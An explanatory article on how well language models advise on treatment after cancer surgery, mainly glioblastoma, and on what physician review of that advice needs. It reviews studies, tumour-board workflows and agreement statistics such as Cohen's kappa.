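# Human oversight of language model advice on adjuvant cancer treatment

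## What is decided after cancer surgery, and where can a language model help?

Adjuvant treatment follows the main treatment for a cancer, usually surgery, and aims to lower the risk that the cancer returns or grows. It can consist of radiotherapy, drugs or both, though some patients should have neither. In large hospitals a tumour board, a regular meeting of specialists, agrees on a recommendation for each patient. Since 2023 researchers have put such cases to language models and compared the answers with those of the specialists. Language models are AI systems, such as GPT-5 and Claude, that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to written questions. The usual proposal is that a doctor checks the model's advice before it reaches a patient. How hard that check is depends on the treatment decision, and a single case shows most of the factors involved.

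### One patient with glioblastoma

A 62-year-old man has had surgery for a tumour in the left temporal lobe of his brain. The surgeon removed everything visible on the scan, and the pathologist reports a glioblastoma, the most common malignant brain tumour in adults. The patient is recovering well and looks after himself at home. But glioblastoma grows into the surrounding brain, so tumour cells almost certainly remain.

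For a man like him, *Radiation Therapy for WHO Grade 4 Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma* (Yeboa, Braunstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends 60 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) of radiation in 30 fractions, or sessions. Radiotherapy should begin about three to six weeks after the operation, and at five sessions a week it takes six weeks. Every day during those weeks, including weekends, he also takes the chemotherapy drug temozolomide at 75 mg per square metre of body surface, which is 150 mg a day if his body surface is 2 square metres. Afterwards he takes 150 to 200 mg per square metre on five days of each 28-day cycle, for six cycles.

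The regimen goes back to a 2005 trial, reported in *Radiotherapy plus concomitant and adjuvant temozolomide for glioblastoma*, that randomly assigned 573 patients at 85 centres to radiotherapy with or without temozolomide. Median survival with the combination was 14.6 months, a modest gain over radiotherapy alone. Little has displaced the regimen in the two decades since, and Bennett (2026), in *New Alliance Trial Aims to Overcome Treatment Resistance in Brain Cancer*, still describes radiation plus chemotherapy as the standard to which a new trial adds a further drug.

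The recommendations of Yeboa and colleagues are a guideline from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO). A guideline is a professional body's published advice on treating a given cancer. ASTRO grades a recommendation "strong" if almost all informed people would make the recommended choice, and "conditional" if most would but a substantial number would not. It strongly recommends the man's radiotherapy and temozolomide. It only conditionally recommends a device that sends alternating electric fields through the scalp for at least 18 hours a day, although median survival in the device's main trial was 20.9 months with it and 16 months without. The best time to start the device has also been in question. CancerNetwork's *TRIDENT Trial Finds No Survival Benefit With Earlier Tumor Treating Fields Use* reports median survival of 17.7 months when patients started it during radiotherapy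 and 17.5 months when they started afterwards. Two good boards could disagree about using the device for this man without either making a mistake.

### What would change his plan

Performance status is a score for how well a patient manages daily life, and doctors use it to judge how much treatment they can tolerate. On the Karnofsky scale, a patient who scores 100 has no complaints, one who scores 60 needs occasional help, and one who scores 40 is disabled and needs special care. The man scores 90. Yeboa and colleagues combine the score with age and frailty as follows.

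| Patient after surgery or biopsy | Radiotherapy | Temozolomide | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70, Karnofsky 60 or more | 60 gray in 30 fractions | During and after | Strong |
| 70 or over, Karnofsky 50 or more | 40.05 gray in 15 fractions | During and after | Conditional |
| Frail | 34 gray in 10 fractions or 25 gray in 5 | None | Conditional |
| Very frail, or Karnofsky 40 or less | None (supportive care) | None | Conditional |

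The table simplifies the boundaries between groups. *Canadian Expert Consensus Recommendations for the Diagnosis and Management of Glioblastoma* (Mason, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) extends the long course to patients aged exactly 70, whom the American guideline places in the next row. Yeboa and colleagues also acknowledge a gap for patients under 70 who score below 60. A patient's score can also change after surgery. A man who scores 50 two days after brain surgery may score 80 a fortnight later, and the treatment decision should use the later score.

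Laboratory results can change the plan more than age does, because they can change the diagnosis. Since the World Health Organization revised its classification in 2021, only tumours without a mutation in the IDH genes count as glioblastoma. With the mutation, the same man would have an astrocytoma and a much longer life expectancy, and his drug schedule might change too. *Concurrent and adjuvant temozolomide for 1p/19q non-co-deleted anaplastic glioma* (van den Bent, Ghisai and colleagues, 2026) reports on 444 patients with grade 3 IDH-mutant tumours. Median survival was 12.5 years for those who had twelve cycles of temozolomide after radiotherapy and 6.0 years for those who had none. Temozolomide during radiotherapy made no significant difference. The European guideline, *EANO guidelines on the diagnosis and treatment of diffuse gliomas of adulthood*, allows doctors to treat a grade 4 IDH-mutant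 astrocytoma like either a glioblastoma or a grade 3 IDH-mutant astrocytoma.

An IDH-mutant tumour that has also lost two chromosome arms, 1p and 19q, is an oligodendroglioma. At grade 3, the standard treatment is radiotherapy plus PCV, a combination of three older drugs, according to *Comparing Isocitrate Dehydrogenase Inhibitors with Procarbazine, Lomustine, and Vincristine Chemotherapy for Oligodendrogliomas*. The radiotherapy is given daily for six weeks. At grade 2, patients may have no immediate treatment, only a scan every few months. Pinkham, Sim and colleagues, in *Management of Adult Patients With Isocitrate Dehydrogenase-Mutant Gliomas in Australia*, accept this approach when little or no tumour remains. NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to fund, also allows vorasidenib, a drug that blocks the mutant enzyme, for patients with grade 2 tumours who do not need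 radiotherapy or chemotherapy yet.

The MGMT result is harder to act on. The gene codes for an enzyme that repairs the damage temozolomide does to DNA. In roughly half of glioblastomas, chemical tags (methylation) switch the gene off, which leaves the tumour more sensitive to the drug. Yeboa and colleagues keep temozolomide for patients without methylation, although *Molecularly matched targeted therapies plus radiotherapy in glioblastoma*, a trial report, calls them unlikely to benefit. In the trial behind the standard regimen, 11% of such patients were alive at three years with temozolomide plus radiotherapy, and none with radiotherapy alone. So for the 62-year-old man, the MGMT result is more useful for judging his prospects than for choosing his treatment. It matters more to the treatment of patients past 65 or 70. *Treatment of Older Adult Patients with Glioblastoma* describes guidelines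 that advise testing these patients and including temozolomide when the tumour is methylated.

Nearly everyone with glioblastoma who is fit enough is offered treatment, but with other cancers the question can be whether to give any further treatment after surgery. Surgery alone cures most patients with stage II colon cancer, in which the tumour has not reached the lymph nodes. Chemotherapy typically lowers their risk of recurrence by only a few percentage points, and oxaliplatin, which oncologists sometimes add for patients at higher risk, can leave lasting numbness in the hands and feet. The patient's own view of whether the small gain justifies the harm may settle the decision.

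### How the tumour board decides

Mason and colleagues write that the care of a patient with glioblastoma should ideally involve neurosurgeons, medical oncologists or neuro-oncologists, radiation oncologists, neuropathologists, radiologists and neurologists. Before the meeting, one of the man's doctors registers him and writes a case summary covering his history, operation, imaging and pathology. The radiologist reviews his scans, and the pathologist reviews his slides. At the meeting, a doctor presents the case, the others question it, and the group agrees on a recommendation. His own doctor then discusses the recommendation with him, and he can refuse it.

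The summary might run to half a page and would give his age, other illnesses and Karnofsky score, how much tumour the surgeon removed, what the scan after the operation showed, the tissue diagnosis, and the IDH and MGMT results. In *ChatGPT in glioma adjuvant therapy decision making* (Haemmerli, 2023), seven brain tumour experts and the model received much the same material, with the imaging described in text. In an ordinary meeting, the board can also check the summary against other sources. If it omits the residual tumour, the radiologist has the scan on the screen, and if it gets the operation wrong, the surgeon who was there can correct it. A model that receives only the summary has no other source against which to check it.

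Tumour boards take a lot of time. *Optimizing the structure of interdisciplinary tumor boards for effective cancer care* describes a German centre with 12 boards for different cancers. Each board at such a centre meets at least weekly, and certification rules require radiologists, pathologists and oncologists to attend all of them. New registration forms and digital tools cut the preparation workload by 22.9% for radiologists and 52.7% for pathologists, which suggests that much of this work was clerical. An earlier hospital audit, *Multidisciplinary team meetings and their impact on workflow*, recorded 83.5 hours of meetings in November 2005, equal to almost three full-time posts in radiology and pathology, and 21 of the 29 scheduled meetings fell outside contracted working hours. Many smaller hospitals have no brain tumour board because they see few such patients and do not employ all the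 specialists. They must refer the patient elsewhere, consult remotely or decide with the staff they have.

### What a language model does with the summary

A doctor enters the summary with an instruction, for instance to recommend adjuvant treatment and a regimen. The model builds its answer in small pieces of text. At each step it computes which piece is likely to come next, given the summary, the instruction and the answer so far. It does this using numbers set during training on text that includes medical papers and guidelines. Many recent models also produce intermediate reasoning before the answer. For the 62-year-old man, this method has a good chance of success because the regimen for fit patients of his age appears often in the literature. But the model does not look anything up unless someone supplies the guideline or a search tool. It can also produce a fluent recommendation when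 the IDH result is missing, because nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will stop.

Hospitals can use this ability at three points, and a mistake has different consequences at each.

A language model can prepare the case summary by condensing letters, operation notes and laboratory reports into the half page that the board will read. This directly addresses the clerical burden. However, errors are hardest to see at this stage because the whole discussion starts from the summary. If the draft changes "IDH-mutant" to "IDH-wildtype", six specialists may reason correctly from the summary and still choose the wrong treatment.

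**Proposing a treatment.** The model recommends a plan before or during the tumor board meeting, or in place of a meeting where no board exists. Most studies test this use. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one model agreed substantially with the board, while another was more cautious and agreed less, so the choice of model matters. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that models from several families tended to recommend more aggressive treatment. In one case, the board advised only radiation after surgery, while models suggested another scan first and then, depending on whether the cancer had recurred, another operation or proton radiotherapy.

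A language model can check a decision after the tumor board has made it. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested this with 17 patients and two models that ran on local computers. In one case, the advice substantially improved the board's recommendation by drawing attention to a follow-up examination that nobody had yet done. One case in 17 is weak evidence of benefit. Checking decisions this way saves the specialists no time, but it lets them form their view before the model's answer can sway them.

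*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (2026) expects hospitals to begin with approved drafting assistants and later add systems inside the patient record. Most importantly, it expects clinicians to make the clinical judgments throughout.

### What physician review has to achieve

Human oversight in this field takes the form of physician review, in which a doctor checks the model's advice before it can affect a patient. Doctors already apply their own judgment to guidelines in a similar way. ASTRO (2025), for example, states that its guidelines do not supersede the considered judgment of physicians and patients. But a guideline is the same text for everyone, and experts have scrutinized it for months, while the model's advice is new each time and the reviewing doctor may be the first person to read it.

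The reviewer has to catch both undertreatment and overtreatment. Advice is undertreatment if it leaves out something included in the reference standard, which is the decision or rating used to score the advice. Recommending radiotherapy without temozolomide for the 62-year-old man would be undertreatment. Adding bevacizumab, which did not lengthen survival in trials of newly diagnosed patients, would be overtreatment. The reviewer must also leave correct advice alone. If a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects 6 of those errors but replaces 5 of the 90 correct recommendations with wrong ones, 9 patients still have a bad plan, only one fewer than without review.

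To oversee the model's advice, the doctor needs the original record as well as the summary, enough knowledge of the disease to form an independent view, and the time and authority to change the plan. Good intentions are not enough, because people tend to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). A fair but demanding standard is that the doctor with the model should do at least as well as the same doctor, or the same board, without it.

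### How studies measure agreement

The simplest measure is concordance, the share of cases in which two sources give the same recommendation. The result depends heavily on what counts as the same. In the head and neck study, one of the two models matched the board in 16 of 17 cases on whether treatment should aim at cure or palliation, but in only 6 on the choice of first-line treatment.

Concordance also flatters a model when most patients get the same treatment. If a board recommends the full glioblastoma regimen for 80 of 100 patients, a program that prints "full regimen" every time reaches 80% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

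κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed concordance and pₑ is the concordance expected by chance. The value of pₑ is the sum, over all possible recommendations, of the share of cases in which the board gives that recommendation times the share in which the model gives it. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

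Suppose the board recommends the full regimen for 80 patients and a shorter one for 20, while the model recommends them for 90 and 10. They agree on the full regimen in 74 cases and on the shorter one in 4, so pₒ is 0.78. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Kappa is therefore 0.04 / 0.26, or about 0.15, compared with exactly 0 for the program that always prints "full regimen". A kappa of 0.15 is poor agreement, even though the board and the model agree in 78% of cases.

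This basic form of kappa counts every disagreement equally, so recommending 15 fractions instead of 30 counts as much as recommending no treatment instead of 30. It is also symmetrical, so swapping the board's and the model's recommendations gives the same figure, regardless of which was right.

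## How good is the advice of language models on treatment after brain tumour surgery?

In February 2023, Haemmerli picked ten patients at random from the 215 glioma cases that the brain tumour board at Geneva University Hospitals had discussed between 2014 and 2022. (Gliomas are the family of tumours that includes glioblastoma, astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma.) Eight of the ten had glioblastoma and two had low-grade gliomas. ChatGPT 3.5 received a summary of each case without the diagnosis and was asked for the best adjuvant treatment and the regimen. Seven experts, five of whom belonged to the board, compared the answers with the board's decisions and scored them from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement), with 5 as neutral.

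| What the experts scored | Median score | Middle half of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3 | 1 to 7.8 |
| Choice of treatment | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Regimen | 7 | 4 to 8 |
| Attention to functional status | 6 | 1 to 7 |
| Overall agreement | 5 | 3 to 7 |

Eight of the ten patients had the same disease, and radiotherapy plus temozolomide is the standard treatment for most people who have it. A model can therefore recommend that combination without identifying the disease, which helps explain how ChatGPT chose treatments fairly well after getting diagnoses wrong. In one case it named a pleomorphic astrocytoma when the patient had glioblastoma, and in another it did not distinguish between a grade II and a grade III astrocytoma. Haemmerli similarly attributes the results to the large literature on glioblastoma treatment, and the model did worse where the literature is thin.

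The regimens were often too incomplete to use as given. Only seven of the ten answers gave a complete radiotherapy schedule, with dose, fractions and weeks, and only five gave a complete chemotherapy schedule, with drugs and doses. All ten included advice to adjust the treatment to the patient's preferences and functional status, but none named an alternative. A doctor treating a frail 78-year-old, for example, needs to know which shorter schedule to use.

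The experts also agreed with one another less than the published figures suggest. Haemmerli reports intraclass correlations of 0.7 to 0.9. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases, with 1 as the maximum. The reported values are for the average of all seven raters, which hides disagreement between them. For a single rater, the value is r / (7 − 6r), where r is the published figure, so the 0.7 for functional status becomes 0.7 / 2.8, or 0.25. Two experts could easily have rated the same answer differently.

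Haemmerli, Sveikata and colleagues asked for a human in the loop "in the early stages of adoption" in their preprint, *ChatGPT in glioma patient adjuvant therapy decision making*. The published version drops that limit and concludes that a human professional must verify the output, because chatbots may be prone to bias and may omit or misread medical information.

### A year of consecutive patients

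This study is mostly of historical interest because it covered only ten cases and tested a model that has long been superseded. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* (Tini, Novi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on brain tumours. It followed 101 consecutive cases at one hospital's tumour board in Siena from May 2024 to May 2025. Because the cases were consecutive, the researchers could not choose easy or famous ones. Fifty-two patients had glioblastoma, 24 had meningioma (a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain), 15 had lower-grade gliomas and 10 had rarer tumours.

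Tini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short summary of each patient in Italian, in a fresh chat, and asked whether to give radiotherapy and, if so, to what target and at what dose. It had one attempt, with no follow-up questions. Their published sample prompt describes a man much like the 62-year-old with glioblastoma, but it contains no IDH or MGMT result. The study also did not score chemotherapy, so it does not show whether GPT-4 would have recommended temozolomide.

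Tini and colleagues compared the answers with the board's decision, which was the treatment every patient received. They also compared them with the opinion of an experienced radiation oncologist who read the same summary without knowing what the board or the model had advised. For the simpler cases, they also used the guidelines of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). The ESMO guideline on high-grade glioma that they cite dates from 2014, seven years before the current tumour classification.

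GPT-4 agreed with the board on whether to irradiate in 77 of the 101 cases, or 76%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 84%. GPT-4 agreed with the specialist in 79% of cases and with the guidelines in 76.7% of the simple cases. The specialist agreed with the board in 90% of cases.

That last figure is the most informative in the study because it shows that most of GPT-4's shortfall came from how it used the summaries, not from how little they contained. The specialist had the same few lines of text and came much closer to matching the board.

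Whether to give radiotherapy is also an easier question than where to aim it and at what dose. In 45 cases both GPT-4 and a human expert recommended radiotherapy, and the model's target matched the physician's in 30 of them (66.7%). Its dose and schedule were within an acceptable range in 36 of the 44 cases (81.8%) where it gave a clear dose. Where the targets differed, the model had sometimes left out an area that the physician meant to treat. If the board also wanted radiotherapy in these 45 cases, counting a mismatched target as a disagreement lowers the model's agreement with the board from 77 cases to 62, or 61%. Counting doses outside the acceptable range could lower it further.

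When Tini and colleagues repeated every query 30 days later, GPT-4 gave the same yes or no in 100 of 101 cases. This consistency is an advantage for some purposes, but it also means that at least 23 of the model's 24 disagreements with the board recurred. A doctor who doubts the model's advice therefore learns almost nothing by asking the same model again.

### Too little treatment or too much?

Tini and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended too little treatment when scored against guidelines and too much when scored against the board. They had sorted the cases in advance by how clear the guidance was. Low-complexity cases had a clear guideline, intermediate ones had some supporting evidence, and high-complexity ones had little or conflicting evidence. The counts below are whole numbers worked back from the published percentages.

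| Complexity | Reference standard | Cases enrolled | Cases analysed | Same advice | Model left radiotherapy out | Model added radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Guidelines | 61 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 0 |
| Intermediate | Board | 26 | 24 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| High | Board | 14 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the simple cases, all 14 disagreements were omissions. In 18 of its 24 disagreements with the board across the whole study, however, GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy for patients whom the board preferred to observe.

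The two results are compatible because the board and the guidelines disagreed. The guidelines recommended radiotherapy in 52 of the 60 simple cases, and GPT-4 recommended it in 38. The board often withheld radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended, and Tini and colleagues put the probability of such a one-sided pattern arising by chance below 1 in 10,000. The board chose radiotherapy for the fewest patients, so GPT-4's answers can count as undertreatment when compared with the guidelines and overtreatment when compared with the board's decisions.

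A good part of GPT-4's "overtreatment" was advice that followed the guideline for patients in whom the board had set the guideline aside. Tini and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it follows from their counts. Of the 18 cases of overtreatment relative to the board, the table accounts for seven. The other 11 must be simple cases or among the six patients missing from the subgroup analysis. Five of those six belonged to the harder groups, so at least six of the 11 were simple cases. In the simple cases analysed, GPT-4 never recommended radiotherapy unless the guideline did too. The board may well have had good reasons to depart from the guideline, such as frailty or the patient's wishes. But recommending a guideline treatment that experts chose to withhold is a different kind of error from recommending an unnecessary treatment, and a reviewing doctor would want to know which error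 GPT-4 had made.

Tini and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 missed 14 treatments recommended by the guidelines because it had learned from its training text that clinicians sometimes spare patients a treatment despite a formal indication. This is possible, but the study did not test it, and a model that simply overlooked the indications would produce the same counts. One of their examples looks like an oversight. GPT-4 did not recommend radiotherapy for a patient with newly diagnosed glioblastoma after the surgeon had removed the visible tumour, although this is one of the clearest indications in the field. In another case, it did not recommend a second course of radiotherapy for an aggressive recurrence.

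In the corresponding example of overtreatment, GPT-4 advised radiotherapy for a frail 80-year-old with a meningioma that doctors had found by accident, while the board advised observation. Tini and colleagues consider undertreatment the more dangerous error, even though it was less frequent than overtreatment when the advice was compared with the board's. For glioblastoma they are surely right, because the tumour will grow back and the patient may not get a second chance at treatment. If the board chooses to observe a small, slow-growing meningioma, it can still decide on radiotherapy after the next scan.

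A disagreement between model and board is weak evidence that the model is wrong when specialists themselves have no settled answer, as with some meningiomas. Concordance with the board was 82% for glioblastoma and other high-grade gliomas, but only 70% for meningioma and 71% for low-grade glioma. According to *Outcomes of early versus late radiotherapy in grade 2 meningiomas*, American and European guidelines recommend surgery or observation for grade 1 tumours and adjuvant radiotherapy for grade 3. For grade 2, they generally recommend radiotherapy if the surgeon could not remove the whole tumour and the patient is in good condition, but they do not settle whether to give it after complete removal. *Adjuvant radiotherapy for WHO grade II meningiomas* attributes the absence of top-level evidence to a lack of trials: of two large randomised trials, one has only recently finished and the other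 should finish in June 2027.

GPT-4 matched the board in 10 of 11 high-complexity cases, although guidance is weakest for these patients. Tini and colleagues suggest that both the experts and the model recommend active treatment when options are few, and they warn that the group is small. The exact 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 11 runs from 59% to nearly 100%, so the model's agreement with the board could be higher or lower in this group than in any other. The intermediate group has the same problem, as the published figure of 85.7% for correctly recommended radiotherapy comes from six of seven patients. Tini and colleagues give an interval of 72% to 99%, but the exact interval starts at 42%.

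Not all models lean towards treatment, either. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports and Recommending Treatment* gave three models the same 35 scan reports of vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance. GPT-4 advised surgery in 26 cases, Gemini in 13 and Bing in 11. These patients were choosing a first treatment, so the result does not apply directly to adjuvant care. Still, a hospital that switched between these models could double or halve the number of operations advised with no change in its patients.

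### How much of the agreement is chance?

Tini and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.606 between GPT-4 and the board, which they call substantial agreement, but any kappa consistent with their own counts would be lower.

The observed agreement, pₒ, is 77/101, or 0.762. Among the 24 disagreements, GPT-4 alone recommended radiotherapy in 18 and the board alone in 6. Let *a* be the number of cases in which both recommended it. GPT-4 then said yes in *a* + 18 cases and no in 83 − *a*, while the board said yes in *a* + 6 and no in 95 − *a*. The agreement expected by chance is

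pₑ = [(*a* + 18)(*a* + 6) + (83 − *a*)(95 − *a*)] / 101²

Kappa is highest when pₑ is lowest. That happens when *a* is 38 or 39, and pₑ is then 5,029/10,201, or 0.493. The highest possible kappa is therefore

κ = (0.762 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.53

If the model and a human expert both recommended radiotherapy in 45 cases (*a* = 45), kappa is 0.52. For kappa to be 0.606, chance agreement would have to be about 0.40, and no value of *a* gives that.

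The difference matters because it changes the label. On the scale that Tini and colleagues use, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. The published figure is substantial only when rounded up, and the corrected one is well within the moderate range.

Other figures in the study are also inconsistent. Tini and colleagues write that they excluded no cases, yet the subgroup percentages account for only 95 of the 101 patients. They also report a concordance of 72% for the ten rare tumours, although ten cases can yield 70% or 80% but nothing in between. These inconsistencies do not overturn the main finding that GPT-4 fell clearly short of a specialist. The subgroup results deserve less trust, because the six missing patients, a quarter as many as all the disagreements with the board, could change them noticeably.

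### A well-written summary is not independent advice

Goldberg, Eisenkolb and colleagues (2025) reported a much more favourable result in *Validity of evidence-based recommendations by a large language model*. They compared 30 summaries that a language model had produced from audio recordings of brain tumour board meetings with 30 written by people. Two raters judged all 60 without knowing which were which. One rater's mean scores were 4.70 for the model and 4.73 for the humans on plausibility, 4.80 and 4.87 on adherence to evidence, and 4.97 and 4.90 on accuracy of references. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the other rater's scores led to the same conclusion.

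Despite its title, this paper tests the model's writing. The specialists had already discussed the patient and reached a decision, and the model had to write up what they said in the usual format. Doing that well could save a board clerical work, but it isn't evidence that the model would have reached the decision by itself.

The study is limited even as a test of writing. Nearly every score was close to the top of the scale, so the ratings did little to separate good summaries from very good ones, and a sample of 30 summaries in each group could miss a rare but serious mistake. Plausibility is also a weak test of accuracy, because someone who had not been at the meeting might see nothing wrong with a summary that changed "observe for three months" to "begin radiotherapy".

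### Systems from 2026

GPT-4 is several model generations old, so the 24% rate of disagreement in Siena is not a reliable estimate for current models. Newer studies on brain tumours have mostly built systems around a model and tested them on prepared cases. They have not repeated the Siena design with a newer model.

The most elaborate system, described by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *TumorBoard*, divides the work as a real tumour board meeting does. It consists of several agents, which are language models that plan steps and use tools such as search. One arranges the patient's records by date. Others cover radiology, tissue diagnosis, molecular results, guidelines and treatment planning, and each must submit short claims with references to the evidence. A critic agent looks for contradictions, outdated sources and missing tests. A component called the safety governor then checks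 whether the evidence for each recommendation is complete and current. It can release the recommendation, qualify it, defer the case to a human or block the advice entirely. A final agent writes the note and cannot overrule a block.

Liu and colleagues tested language model advice on 360 cases made from public data and expert-written vignettes. Seventy-two concerned planning after surgery, and the rest covered first diagnosis, follow-up, recurrence and a set of safety tests. The reference standard was a map of acceptable actions for each case, prepared by two clinical authors and settled in a third step by adjudication. An advantage over scoring against a single board decision is that the system gets credit for any valid alternative.

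The main measure, action F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the system's recommended actions that are on the map and the share of actions on the map that the system recommends. If the map has five actions and the system recommends four, three of which are on the map, the shares are 0.75 and 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

| Version | Action F1 | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.612 | 14.2% |
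| With retrieval of guideline text | 0.659 | 11.3% |
| Specialist agents in free discussion | 0.708 | 8.7% |
| Specialist agents with structured claims ("typed council") | 0.741 | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.772 | 3.9% |
| Full system with the governor removed | 0.776 | 11.7% |

The first and fifth rows are encouraging. With the same underlying model and the same limit on generated text, the full system made harmful recommendations about a quarter as often as the model alone. It also did fairly well when Liu and colleagues deleted a decisive finding from the record: it deferred 84.2% of the cases it should have deferred, and 5.8% of its recommendations were harmful. With an outdated guideline, the harmful share was higher, at 7.2%. The governor also increased unnecessary deferrals by 4.3 percentage points.

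The fourth and sixth rows should match, because Liu and colleagues describe the typed council as the full system without the safety governor. Yet one row has a harmful rate of 6.8% and the other 11.7%. Depending on which row is right, the governor lowers the harmful rate by about three percentage points or about eight, and it either improves the choice of actions by 0.031 or makes it very slightly worse. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also do not name the underlying language model, which makes the result hard to check or compare with others.

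The scores above do not isolate advice on adjuvant treatment, because they pool the postoperative cases with 288 cases of other kinds. Liu and colleagues state that the full system beat the typed council in the postoperative cases too. None of the 360 cases passed through a working tumour board, where pathology reports arrive late and referral letters are incomplete.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system in which the language model does most of its work before any patient's case comes in. ArgEval reads glioblastoma guidelines and lists the treatment options. For each option, it draws up arguments for and against, each with a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition for when it applies. For example, one argument against an option applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain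 with a vital function or if the patient's Karnofsky score is below 50. When a case comes in, the system drops the arguments whose conditions are not met and calculates a score from the rest.

The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Arguments on the same side have a combined strength of 1 minus the product of their (1 − strength) values, so two supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If one argument of 0.3 opposes them, the balance in favour is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An option that starts at a neutral 0.5 then rises by half of the remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.75. If the patient's condition worsens and the argument of 0.6 no longer applies, the score falls to 0.60, and the doctor can trace the drop to the loss of that argument.

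Dejl and colleagues report that ArgEval performs competitively with a reasoning language model while using a fraction of the computation. When a doctor finds a mistake, they correct the shared argument behind the advice, which changes the advice for every later patient to whom that argument applies. Correcting a model in an ordinary chat changes the advice for only one patient. In one case study, a correction that started from a single example substantially improved the system's performance. A mistaken correction would spread just as efficiently, so someone would have to review the doctors' changes.

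*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how current models perform without such scaffolding. It used recordings of real tumour board meetings on many cancers, and the best model scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching the board's conclusions. Another language model did the scoring, and more than a third of the discussions concerned metastatic disease, so the score is weak evidence of how well models would advise on a routine glioblastoma after surgery.

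Newer models also accept images, so they might not need the written description of the scan that Haemmerli and Tini and colleagues both supplied. In *Performance of GPT-5 in Brain Tumor MRI Reasoning*, Safari, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5 on questions about brain tumour scans. They found moderate accuracy, which they judged too low for clinical use. For now, the advice still depends on a radiologist's description of the scan, and on the model receiving that description intact.

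## How good is the advice in other cancers, and what is it measured against?

In *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*, Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether patients with early breast cancer should have chemotherapy after surgery, before any endocrine therapy. The study included 844 patients, more than eight times as many as the brain tumour study in Siena. All 844 had the most common type of breast cancer, which grows in response to hormones and does not carry extra HER2, a protein that speeds growth. Almost all patients with this type take endocrine therapy, drugs that block oestrogen or lower its level, for years after surgery.

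### Chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery

A laboratory test called Oncotype DX helps with this decision. It measures the activity of 21 genes in the removed tumour and gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. A score of 26 or more means high risk and usually leads to chemotherapy. For women past the menopause, a lower score usually means endocrine therapy is enough. For younger women with scores from 16 to 25, it is unclear whether endocrine therapy is enough.

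Doctors had ordered the test for all 844 patients and recorded their recommendations before and after seeing the score. Of these patients, 607 came from routine practice in Naples and 237 from PRO BONO, a study at several hospitals. Buonaiuto and colleagues later gave GPT-4o each patient's age, menopausal status, pathology results and type of operation, and asked for a recommendation first without the score and then with it.

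| | Naples | PRO BONO |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy advised before the test: doctors | 58% | 54% |
| Chemotherapy advised before the test: GPT-4o | 38% | 43% |
| Agreement before the test (kappa) | 68% (0.38) | 70% (0.40) |
| Chemotherapy advised after the test: doctors | 24% | 28% |
| Chemotherapy advised after the test: GPT-4o | 24% | 25% |
| Agreement after the test (kappa) | 93% (0.81) | 90% (0.74) |
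| Doctors' advice unchanged by the test | 56% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's advice unchanged by the test | 68% | 60% |

GPT-4o undertreated relative to the doctors' first recommendation, but that recommendation was a poor reference standard, since the Naples doctors abandoned it in 44% of cases once they had the score. The doctors' final decision is a better standard. Buonaiuto and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o's first answer matched it, but their figures give a range. In Naples, GPT-4o changed its answer for 32% of patients, and its second answer differed from the doctors' final decision for 7%. Because there were only two options, its first answer must have differed from the final decision for between 25% and 39% of patients. The doctors' first recommendation differed for 44%, so GPT-4o came closer. In PRO BONO, the range for GPT-4o is 30% to 50% and the doctors' figure is 37%, so either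 could have been closer.

GPT-4o's restraint had a cost for the patients who did need chemotherapy. Among Naples patients with scores of 26 or more, 37.3% had doctors who kept to their recommendation while GPT-4o changed its own. Presumably the doctors had planned chemotherapy from the start and GPT-4o advised it only after the score came in. A hospital that could not afford the test would have had no such correction. Nor could GPT-4o stand in for the test. When Buonaiuto and colleagues asked it to predict the score, it placed 37 of the 98 high-risk Naples patients past the menopause in the low-risk group. (Their abstract gives an even lower success rate for these patients, 43% instead of 62%.)

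The 93% agreement after the test is less impressive than it looks, because the test score is enough to decide most cases. If everyone with a score of 26 or more had received chemotherapy and nobody else had, 110 of the Naples patients would have been treated, while the doctors treated 146. That rule could have agreed with the doctors in up to 94% of cases without a language model.

The figure also leaves out which drugs the patients would take. After the test, the Naples doctors chose a drug that shuts down the ovaries plus an aromatase inhibitor (which stops the body from making oestrogen) for 99 patients, while GPT-4o chose that combination for 7. GPT-4o also recommended tamoxifen, an older drug, far more often than the doctors did. The doctors and GPT-4o cannot have agreed on any one regimen for more patients than the smaller of their two counts for it. Adding up those smaller counts shows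 that they agreed on the full regimen for at most about 81% of patients.

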